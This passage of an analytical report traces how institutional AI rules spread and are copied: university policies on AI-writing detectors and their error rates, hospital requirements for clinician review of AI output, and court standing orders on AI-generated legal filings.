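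The same thing then happened to Washington State. Davis had written that the university "does not endorse" any detector and would continue to refuse to accept one as the only evidence against a student. In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a critic on the Washington State University Faculty Senate's forum took this to mean that all detection software was now prohibited. In May 2026, the university's guidance, *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, still described Turnitin's detector as part of its course software. Someone drafting rules at another institution could therefore find three different accounts of Washington State's position.

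Michigan State warns on its page that detectors should not serve as the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student" and recommends "further scrutiny and human judgment". Turnitin's own disclaimer has the same words in the same order, which is much better evidence of copying than a shared opinion would be. The university had borrowed the statement from the company whose product it was declining to offer, though in this case the statement was true and did no harm.

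Davis's figures also came second-hand. He cited a guide from a law library in San Diego for Turnitin's false-positive rate and gave it as 1–2%, though Turnitin claims less than 1%. He then repeated Vanderbilt's calculation for Washington State, which had run 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in autumn 2024. At 1%, the detector had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them wrongly. But a false-positive rate applies only to human-written work, and by 2024 students had been using ChatGPT for nearly two years. If AI had written a tenth of the assessments, the figure would fall only slightly, to 1,337. A bigger weakness is that the memo does not report how many assessments the detector actually flagged, although Washington State had run it on them and could have reported the number.

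According to the memo, 33% of the university hearing boards' cases on AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's result. Instructors kept bringing cases that the university's rules already barred, which is an example of decoupling. The figure doesn't show that a third of the accused were innocent. Several faculty members objected that the university was cancelling a tool because of a use it had already forbidden, and said they had found the score useful as a prompt to look more closely. Davis replied that most peer institutions did not use detectors and that the complaints from students were concerning. The subscription's renewal date determined the timing of the cancellation.

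### What a flag is worth

An instructor with a flagged paper in front of her needs to know how likely it is that AI wrote this one, and neither 750 nor 1,485 can tell her. The answer depends on the share of all papers that are AI-written (a), the share of those that the detector catches (c) and the false-positive rate (f):

share of flagged papers that are AI-written = ac / (ac + (1 − a)f).

If 10% of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers were AI-written and the detector caught 80% of those, it would correctly flag 6,000 of 7,500. Students would have written the other 67,500, and the detector would wrongly flag 67,500 × f of them, where f is its false positive rate.

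| False-positive rate | Human-written papers flagged | All papers flagged | Share of flagged papers that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 338 | 6,338 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 675 | 6,675 | 89.9% |
| 4% | 2,700 | 8,700 | 69.0% |

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest papers, about one in ten of the papers it flags is a student's own work. If it wrongly flags 4%, the share rises to nearly one in three, although its vendor could still advertise that it clears 96% of honest papers.

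The result also depends heavily on the share of papers that are AI-written. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag is right 99% of the time if half of the papers are AI-written, but only 45% of the time if one in a hundred is. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) discusses figures published by Turnitin for Australia, where 53.6% of submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI and 10% contained more than 80% AI-written text. The 10% in the table is therefore plausible, though Turnitin's figures come from its own detector and include its mistakes.

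Students also face the test repeatedly. If a detector falsely flags 1% of honest papers and its errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 40 papers for a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because software that wrongly flags a student's writing once is likely to do it again. Fewer students therefore get a false flag, but some of them get several.

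### The tests of 2023 and the tests since

Early independent tests gave universities good reason to distrust detectors. Several are summarised in Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), written by a working group at the Canadian university to steer its teachers away from detectors. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors in 2023, including Turnitin's, and none reached 80% accuracy. Walters found false-positive rates from zero to 31% across 16 detectors, with Turnitin among the better ones. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate. In 2024 Perkins and colleagues found that seven detectors averaged 39.5% accuracy on AI text, and that Turnitin's accuracy fell from 50% to 7.9% on lightly altered text.

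The best-known finding from this period is that detectors often mistook non-native speakers' writing for AI output. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for foreign applicants, and on essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and almost none of the others. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. This is probably because people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more regular sentences, which makes their prose predictable. The failure was serious, but the study tested products on sale in early 2023 and did not include Turnitin's. According to Idaho Pressbooks, later peer-reviewed research, particularly on Turnitin, has not found the same bias in text written entirely by humans.

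Newer products have done far better. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, drawn from novels, news, blogs, résumés and two kinds of customer review. They had four AI models each write a matching set, then tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the open-source detector 95%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model. An institution that tested a free detector and one that tested a good commercial detector could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI detectors, even if both tests were honest.

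Because every detector scores on its own scale, Jabarian and Imas suggest comparing them using a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate an institution will accept. The institution adjusts each detector's threshold until its false-positive rate on text known to be human-written is under the cap, then checks how much AI text the detector still catches. Only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without a serious loss of accuracy. A written rule that sets a cap would also stay useful longer than one that states how well detectors work, because the institution can retest detectors against the same cap as the technology changes.

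The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test in June 2026 with newer AI models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages by professional writers. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. When the AI models wrote from a simple request, the detectors missed at most 1% of the passages. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

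A detector that makes no mistakes on 495 passages could still have an actual false-positive rate of 0.6%, so Epoch's test can't show by itself that a product meets a 0.5% cap. More importantly, neither study included Turnitin or any student essays. Results for novelists and scientists may not hold for first-year students writing in their second language, so a university would want to see how a detector performs on work its own students wrote before ChatGPT.

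There is also a theoretical argument that detection is bound to fail, which Vanderbilt hinted at in 2023 when it questioned whether detection was even possible. Sadasivan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance that a detector will score a random AI text above a random human one. If D measures how far the two kinds of writing differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), that chance is at most 1 − (1 − D)²/2. As AI writing becomes more like human writing, D falls towards 0 and even the best possible detector gets closer to guessing at random. The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish when D will fall. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram's chance of scoring the AI text higher was never below 0.9979, which would put D at 0.93 or more, so the models of 2025 evidently still wrote very differently from people.

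### Has "detectors do not work" gone out of date?

The general claim that AI-writing detectors are unreliable is out of date. It was a reasonable summary of the evidence in 2023, but by 2026 it was false of the best products on long texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. It remains much closer to the truth for texts that mix human and AI writing, which many students now produce.

Universities have nevertheless kept repeating the claim that detectors are unreliable, often citing the old evidence. When Waterloo, in Ontario, dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025, its announcement, *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), cited Perkins, Weber-Wulff and Sadasivan. Mount Royal University cited the same three studies eleven months later, along with Waterloo's announcement. Its working group may have taken the references from Waterloo or found them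 independently, since all three are well known. Mount Royal's advisory does not mention Jabarian and Imas or Epoch AI.

One figure in the advisory, a 9% false-positive rate, can be traced more clearly, from OpenAI to McGill University to Mount Royal. The working group quotes McGill's guidance, which says in the present tense that OpenAI puts its detector's false-positive rate at 9% and that other detectors have similar rates. The advisory was still using the figure as evidence about detectors in general three years after OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, even though the advisory's next sentence mentions the withdrawal.

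Statements about which AI models a detector can recognise date even faster. In December 2023 UC Irvine (2023) told its staff that Turnitin claimed to detect only GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, "most of the time", GPT-4. The University of Alabama wrote in *Turnitin AI writing detection unavailable* that it had dropped the detector because the software checked only against an older ChatGPT. But Turnitin kept updating its software, and its current list has more than 30 models, the newest from March 2026. In August 2026 the University of Georgia's *Academic Honesty and Generative AI* still said that the detector was trained on GPT-3.5 and warned that students who could afford a better model would be harder to catch.

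Outdated text can also overstate a detector's accuracy. In 2026, Seton Hall University's *Turnitin AI Detection* still stated that the tool identifies 97% of writing by ChatGPT and GPT-3. That figure dates from the tool's launch, and the name "ChatGPT" has since been used for many different models.

Lakehead University, also in Ontario, has revised the claim but remains cautious. Its 2025–26 guidance, *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* (2025), acknowledges that detectors "have come a long way" and steers instructors towards Pangram or Turnitin and away from free online tools, but still strongly advises against using a result as the only evidence.

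The next list of peer universities that "rejected AI detection" could easily include Southampton and other British universities that turned against Turnitin in 2026 over its use of students' work. That would present a dispute over data as evidence about the detector's accuracy. Southampton decided not to renew its contract because Turnitin planned to change its licence so that it could train AI on students' work, as the university explained in *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin*. Newcastle and Westminster have also decided to leave, according to Luckhurst (2026) in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*. University College London is reconsidering its use of Turnitin amid the same concern, as Times Higher Education reported in *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026).

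### A good score can still be poor evidence

Much of Mount Royal's argument still holds after the newer tests, because it concerns what a university may fairly do with a score. Like most Canadian universities, Mount Royal decides misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that guilt must be more likely than not. The working group gives three reasons why a flag should not count as proof, even if it is right nine times out of ten and so appears to meet that standard easily.

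Turnitin warns customers not to rely on the score alone. The warning is awkward for universities that do, though the company may include it simply to protect itself. The working group also borrows an argument from Bassett and colleagues (2026), who consider a detector that catches 90% of AI texts and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The chance that a flagged paper is AI-written ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students use AI, which the university doesn't know.

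The arithmetic is right, but it makes the uncertainty look larger than it usually is. The chance that a flagged paper was written by AI falls below 50% only if AI wrote fewer than about 1.1% of all papers, and it exceeds 95% if AI wrote more than 17%. A university can estimate the share that AI wrote if it knows how often the detector flags AI-written papers (c) and human-written papers (f) by its own students. The estimate is (F − f)/(c − f), where F is the share of all papers flagged. With Bassett's rates, the estimate is about 10% if the detector flags 10% of papers, and about 1% if it flags 2%. However, few universities have measured those rates, and an average for the whole university is little help in judging one student in one seminar.

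The third reason is the strongest. A plagiarism report points to a source that the student and the instructor can both read and argue about, but an AI score gives them nothing to check. An innocent student can't show where the software went wrong, and can only try to prove by other means that she wrote her essay. Better accuracy would reduce the number of students in this position without helping those who remain. Bassett and colleagues point out that the supposed hallmarks of AI text, such as formal vocabulary and predictable structure, come from the human writing the models were trained on. The working group adds that an instructor who has seen a high score is more likely to read those features as a sign of guilt. In that case, the "other evidence" that careful policies require may not be independent of the score.

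The best-documented case of how this can affect students comes from Australian Catholic University (ACU). In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, an investigation for Australia's ABC News, Bergin (2025) reported that internal documents showed nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct there in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, but would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

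One of them, a final-year nursing student named Madeleine, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this was part of why she didn't get a graduate job. A paramedic student, whose essay the detector had scored at 84%, handed over dozens of pages to show that he had written it. When he asked for the evidence against him, the university sent him his own essay again without the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, which the university says it no longer does.

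ACU told the ABC that it had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's result was the only evidence. The emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. They also show that the university knew of problems with the detector for more than a year before dropping it in March 2025.

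## Hospital AI policies and the clinician who is meant to catch errors

Hospitals mostly handle the risk of AI errors by requiring a clinician to review the system's output before it affects a patient. The rule is attractive because doctors already answer for their decisions and usually have information about a patient that the software lacks. But it depends on busy clinicians noticing when a plausible answer is wrong.

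### How a rule reaches a hospital

The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals. Its standards are hard to refuse because a hospital needs accreditation before it can bill public and private insurers (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026, *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, to spread good practice on AI to more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations.

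That September the partners published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, eight pages of guidance on topics including governance, data security, monitoring and staff training. It drew on earlier frameworks, among them CHAI's own and one from the federal standards agency NIST. In May 2026 CHAI followed it with a set of detailed playbooks, and about a week later the Joint Commission launched a certification programme. The certification is voluntary and covers how a hospital governs AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It does not validate any AI product. CHAI acknowledges in its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that the playbooks "directly informed" the certification, so advice that appears in both does not come from two independent sources.

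None of this is a condition of accreditation yet, but it still puts pressure on hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues point out that courts may consult guidance from reputable bodies when deciding what reasonable care requires. The law firm Baker Donelson warns in *AI Governance in Health Care* that organisations without a comparable framework "may face heightened scrutiny". Malpractice insurers could add pressure through their policy terms, but there is little public evidence of what they require.

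Professional and trade associations supply much of the wording in hospital AI policies. The American Medical Association has a toolkit for writing them. The Kansas Health Institute (KHI) published an *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) in August. The non-profit arm of the Kansas Hospital Association helped fund the template, and the association had already presented it in a webinar in June. A hospital enters its name, ticks the clauses it wants and deletes the instructions. In New York, an association of community health centres, CHCANYS (2026), offers a model policy with "[Company]" where the name should go. These templates are designed to be copied, so hospitals that use them will have matching sentences.

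Companies that sell electronic record systems also influence the rules, because they decide which AI features in those systems are available for a hospital to approve. The University of Kentucky's *2025 Guidelines and Recommendations for Generative AI in Clinical Care* (2025) strongly advise staff against using generative AI outside the university's secure systems, which include its record system, Epic. New AI features inside Epic still need the hospital's approval.

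### Four policies side by side

Kentucky tells its clinicians to "ensure expert and human oversight" and to verify AI output. The *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) of Mount Sinai, a large New York health system, requires that users be able to override any decision an AI tool makes, "ensuring that human oversight is always present". The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026) requires staff to review AI output before acting on it. *Generative AI and Machine Learning*, a policy summary from Reid Health in Indiana, forbids using AI where its decision could harm a patient unless qualified staff confirm the decision.

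The four policies agree on the idea but share almost no distinctive wording with each other or with the Joint Commission's guidance. Kentucky and Mount Sinai couldn't have copied that guidance, since they issued their rules months earlier. The guidance also doesn't require a clinician to check each output. The closest it comes is a mention of "keeping humans in the decision-making process". It lists overreliance on AI as a risk, but the harms it names are depersonalised care and ethical dilemmas, not missed errors.

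Direct evidence that these hospitals copied the review rule from one another is therefore thin. They had other places to get it. Kentucky cites the American Medical Association, the American Nurses Association and the World Health Organization. Doctors were signing off notes and test results long before AI, and in some places the law now demands the same for AI. A Texas statute that took effect in September 2025 requires healthcare providers to review every record AI creates, as the San Antonio Report explained in its coverage of one local health system's new policy. (Cities have adopted similar review clauses for their own staff.)

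The policies contain oddities that could help someone trace copying later. Nebraska's policy calls the responsible human a "learner intermediary". This is almost certainly a mistake for "learned intermediary", a doctrine in American product liability law under which a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. No other hospital policy is known to contain the phrase, so finding it in another would strongly suggest copying. Mount Sinai's policy, first issued in January 2025, lists "Bard" as an example of generative AI, although Google had renamed the chatbot Gemini eleven months before. The drafters had either started writing before the change or borrowed an older list.

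Mount Sinai's definition of an "AI Tool" has a more serious error. It covers software that uses AI and "can independently change its own analytical methods". ChatGPT and most diagnostic programs do not change their own methods during use. They stay the same until the developer releases a new version. Read literally, the definition excludes most of the tools the policy is about, including several that the policy names.

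Reid Health requires staff who work with AI to understand how it makes decisions and why it produces specific outcomes. Nobody can do that reliably for a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Kentucky's own guidelines warn that it is difficult to explain how generative AI arrived at an output. A nurse at Reid Health who uses a large language model can't follow the rule, so it encourages decoupling, a gap between written policy and actual practice.

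The phrase "learned intermediary" is revealing because the doctrine settles who is responsible, and hospital policies often use the review rule for the same purpose. Under Nebraska's policy, a qualified human "remains accountable" for decisions AI has influenced. Making a doctor accountable in a written policy does not ensure that she will notice an error.

### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known medical experiment on it in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each of three causes was. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably good AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased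 model, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points. The researchers also showed clinicians which part of the X-ray the model had relied on, which should have exposed the bias. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was small enough to be due to chance.

That model only classified X-rays. A language model writes fluent arguments for its diagnosis, which might make its errors easier or harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM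 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Doctors with the sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the cases with errors must have averaged about 28 points.

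The trial was small, and its AI tool was wrong half the time, an error rate no hospital would accept. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. But these doctors had more training in AI than most hospital policies require, and they were free to ignore the tool's advice.

Checking AI output may be harder in real hospital work than in an experiment, because errors are rarer. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Rosalia Tungaraza, who leads AI at Baptist Health in Florida, told The Wall Street Journal that once an AI has worked five times in a row, an employee starts to wonder about the worst that could happen if she doesn't double-check. Tungaraza trusts doctors to check AI summaries of patient visits because their careers are at stake, but the health system may require other staff to sign off on their own checks, though a signature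 would not prove that they had read the output.

### When review helps

Hospitals should still keep the reviewer. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 notes and gets 50 of them wrong. A clinician who catches 65% of the wrong notes leaves 17 or 18 in the record, which is far better than 50, but hospitals should not assume that review catches them all.

The 65% comes from a study of skin disease, where it measures something slightly different. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right ones abandoned. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was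 wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times, or 65%.

Physicians who thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source did support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with supportive-looking sources may simply have been more convincing. Even so, the result points to a problem with Nebraska's requirement that decision-support tools provide source references or other context, where feasible, so that users can validate the output. Citations help doctors who read them sceptically, but they can also persuade a doctor to give up a correct diagnosis.

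Specialists checking a narrow task did much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations, and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. A pathologist can check the AI's prediction against the tissue, whereas a doctor working from a written case has less evidence to check a fluent argument against.

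Hospitals can also tell reviewers where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The approach is promising, but it relies on software for part of the checking, and the light will be green if all the models make the same mistake.

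Relying on clinicians to catch errors also assumes that they are better judges than the AI, which is no longer safe to assume. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion first or second, but the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone. A reviewer can therefore introduce errors by overruling a correct answer. These experiments favour the AI somewhat, because someone has already examined the patient and written up the relevant facts. On a ward, gathering those facts is much of the doctor's job, and she may know that the patient is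 confused or that the medication list is out of date.

KHI's newer material reflects some of this. Its *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) warns that clinicians may be unable to oversee AI meaningfully on a task they couldn't evaluate themselves. It recommends that trainee doctors learn to read a basic chest X-ray unaided before they use radiology AI. This is more useful than "ensure human oversight" because a supervisor can check whether a trainee has done it.

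### "It works at other hospitals"

Hospital rules often also assume that a tool other hospitals have approved or used will work equally well locally. The Epic Sepsis Model is the classic counterexample. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic built a program that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, though few had published how well it worked. They already had Epic's record system, so they could switch the model on without buying anything new, and each could see that many others were using it.

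Wong and colleagues did so in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. A coin toss would manage 50%. Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83%, but at Michigan the result was 63%. With the alert set at a threshold in the range Epic recommended, the consequences were as follows:

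| | Stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert was correct | 843 |
| Patient had sepsis but the model raised no alert | 1,709 |

Seven out of eight alerts were false, and the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. A rule that clinicians must review AI output could have dealt with the false alerts, though the reviews would have taken time and patience. It would not have helped with the 1,709 missed cases, because there was no alert to review. Staff might even have been slower to suspect sepsis in patients the model had not flagged, though the study didn't test that.

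A model can do worse in a new hospital because the patients are older or sicker, staff order tests at different times, or the hospital uses a different definition of sepsis. Epic's model also counted antibiotic orders as a warning sign, so it sometimes issued an alert after a doctor had begun to treat the infection. Epic objected in 2021 that hospitals had to tune the model before using it. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first, which is a reason for a hospital not to rely on the model's use elsewhere.

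The Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to ensure that tools are suitably tuned or tested on local data. Mount Sinai requires an internal evaluation before it approves any tool that uses sensitive information, then reviews tools used in patient care at least quarterly for two years. Many hospitals do less. In survey research cited by Palmieri and colleagues, Nong and colleagues found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The survey data are from 2023, before the Joint Commission and CHAI issued their guidance, so the figures may have risen since.

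Small hospitals have the most trouble. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and KHI acknowledges that many rural ones can't afford independent validation. It advises them to ask the vendor whether anyone has tested the tool in a comparable setting, and to record the answer even if it is "not tested".

Besides the cost, a small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to check a model for bias. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and Michigan's rate of sepsis would see about 70 cases. If the model caught a third of them, the hospital could conclude that the model's true detection rate was probably between 22% and 44%, which is precise enough to identify a very poor model. But if only ten of the 70 patients belonged to a minority group, the range for that group would run from almost zero to over 60%, and the hospital would learn very little about bias.

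Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work when an authoritative body could do much of it once, as state boards do when they license doctors. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to do it. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that a coalition with so much industry involvement would entrench the dominant vendors. Central testing would help small hospitals a great deal, but some local work would remain. Epic's model had looked good in Epic's own tests on several health systems, which did not guarantee that it would work well at others.

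### What "HIPAA-compliant" covers

Vendors often advertise AI tools as "HIPAA-compliant". The label refers to the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, whose relevant parts protect the privacy and security of patients' information. A vendor that handles such information for a hospital must sign a contract called a business associate agreement. Both the vendor and the hospital must also maintain safeguards such as access controls, and limit most uses of the data to the minimum necessary. These rules do not require anyone to check whether the tool's answers are correct, though a hurried reader may mistake the label for a medical endorsement.

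KHI's guide shows how easily the two questions can merge. It sorts tasks by risk and tools by security level, and permits high-risk tasks, which include AI-generated diagnoses, only with tools at the highest security level. The guide covers bias, oversight and staff training in other sections, but a drafter who copied only the table that matches tasks to tools would have a rule that appears to let software diagnose patients because it protects data well. Kentucky's preference for AI inside Epic carries a similar risk. It is sound advice about where to put patients' data, but it doesn't ensure that a tool is accurate, since the sepsis model was also inside Epic.

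## Court orders on AI in legal filings

American courts began writing AI rules because of one case, Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury suit against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. The plaintiff's lawyers had filed a brief citing decisions that nobody could find. On 4 May 2023 the judge ordered them to explain themselves, noting that six of the cases and the quotations from them appeared to be bogus. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for his research, and its answers had included an assurance that they were reliable. The New York Times reported the story on 27 May, and in June the judge sanctioned the lawyers.

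A chatbot can invent a case because it generates text that fits the pattern of legal writing, and a made-up citation may fit as well as a real one. It can also give a real citation that belongs to a different dispute. In *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown describe asking an early version of ChatGPT for a Tennessee case about dog noise. It gave them a real citation, but to a medical malpractice case in Texas.

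### The first four weeks

Federal judges can issue standing orders, which are rules for the cases in their own courtrooms. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas posted the first one on AI three days after the newspaper report. At least eight more judges and courts in the United States and Canada had followed by the end of June. The table sets Starr's order beside five of theirs:

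| Date in 2023 | Judge or court | Applies to | What filers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | Starr, northern Texas | Generative AI | Certify that AI drafted nothing, or that a person checked its text "using print reporters or traditional legal databases" |
| 31 May | Fuentes, northern Illinois | Generative AI | Disclose AI use and "the specific AI tool that was used" |
| 6 June | Baylson, eastern Pennsylvania | Any AI | Disclose "that AI has been used in any way" and certify every citation |
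| 8 June | Vaden, Court of International Trade | Generative AI | Identify the program and the passages, and certify that no confidential information got out |
| 23 June | Court of King's Bench, Manitoba | Any AI | "indicate how artificial intelligence was used" |
| 26 June | Supreme Court of Yukon | Any AI | State "the tool used and for what purpose" |

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Judicial Order Related to Lawyer Use of Generative AI* dates Judge Gabriel Fuentes's order to 31 May, and Law360 covered the order on 2 June in *Magistrate Quotes 2001 A Space Odyssey in Setting AI Court Rules* (2023). Grossman, Grimm and Brown date it to 8 June, the same day as Judge Stephen Vaden's, although the link in their own footnote contains "5-31-23". Anyone who repeats the 8 June date may well have taken it from their article.

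These six rules share little distinctive wording. All six were written in response to the same scandal, so their timing alone doesn't show copying. The evidence of copying comes from other orders.

### Where Starr's list went

Starr gave "ChatGPT, Harvey.AI, or Google Bard" as examples of generative AI. ChatGPT and Bard were obvious examples in 2023, but Harvey is a more specialised product for law firms, and "Harvey.AI" is its web address rather than its name. By April 2024 at least eight other American courts and tribunals had named the same three products in the same order. They included bankruptcy courts in Texas and Oklahoma, federal judges in Arizona and Colorado, and the Illinois Human Rights Commission. Two federal judges in California used the same list but added a fourth product, CoCounsel, before Bard.

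Some judges acknowledged borrowing from Starr. The Oklahoma bankruptcy court named him when it quoted his warning that AI systems "hold no allegiance to any client". Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, Starr's colleague in northern Texas, adopted his text word for word. Starr's first version, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, applied only to attorneys. He later added people who represent themselves. Kacsmaryk's copy includes them, so it must come from the revised version. It also repeats Starr's warning about AI platforms "in their current states", although that phrase described the platforms as they were several months earlier.

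Other acknowledgements are misleading. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Cole of Chicago wrote in July 2023 that he had based his rule on Starr's, but much of its operative wording is close to that of an order by Fuentes, who sat in the same court. One sentence is the same in both, except that Cole's requires disclosure from any party "using AI", whereas Fuentes's order was about generative AI throughout. Cole had either dropped the word "generative" or thought it made no difference.

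The wording of the Colorado orders is better evidence of copying than the product list. In February 2024 Judge S. Kato Crews required filers to certify that their citations were to "actual existing cases or cited authority". The phrase "or cited authority" is redundant, since every citation refers to cited authority. It reappears in Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as part of "actual non-fictitious cases or cited authority". Wang sits on the same court as Crews and probably worked from his order or a closely related one. She changed "Google Bard" to "Google Gemini", the chatbot's name since early 2024, and kept "Harvey.AI".

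A plaintiff in Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition asked Wang to withdraw her order, arguing among other things that it compelled speech and intruded on lawyers' confidential preparation. She ruled in April 2026 that his arguments had no merit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) agrees, noting that courts have long required certificates about word counts and the delivery of documents. Wang was judging her own order, and she ruled on whether she could require the certificate, not on whether it was a good idea.

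Both draft and finished rules spread. In December 2023 the federal court in Detroit proposed a rule that defined generative AI as learning "from a large reference database of examples", and it took public comments until 19 January. On 1 February two state judges in western New York put the same definitions and disclosure requirement into effect. A third judge there said he had combined rules from New Jersey and Manhattan.

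Judges sometimes combined sources without saying so. *General Order 2025-04* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, warns that "certain technologies may produce factually or legally inaccurate content and should never replace" a lawyer's judgment. The neighbouring Eastern District had used the same thirteen words in a 2023 local rule. But the Southern District's examples begin with "ChatGPT, Harvey.AI", the same two that Starr listed first. In April 2025 the Eastern District was still quoting its own rule with the names "Google Bard" and "Bing AI Chat".

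### TensorFlow goes to court

The clearest shared error comes from Texas state courts. On 9 June 2023, Judge Roy Ferguson, whose court serves five counties in far west Texas, signed a *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence*. He listed "ChatGPT, Harvey.AI, Google Bard, TensorFlow, OpenAI, Bing, and many others" as generative AI systems. TensorFlow and OpenAI are not generative AI systems. TensorFlow is a software library for building machine-learning programs, and OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT.

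The Wichita County 30th District Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains both mistakes, and the surrounding paragraph is almost identical. Two judges are very unlikely to have added TensorFlow to Starr's list independently, so this is good evidence of copying, either directly from Ferguson or through another court.

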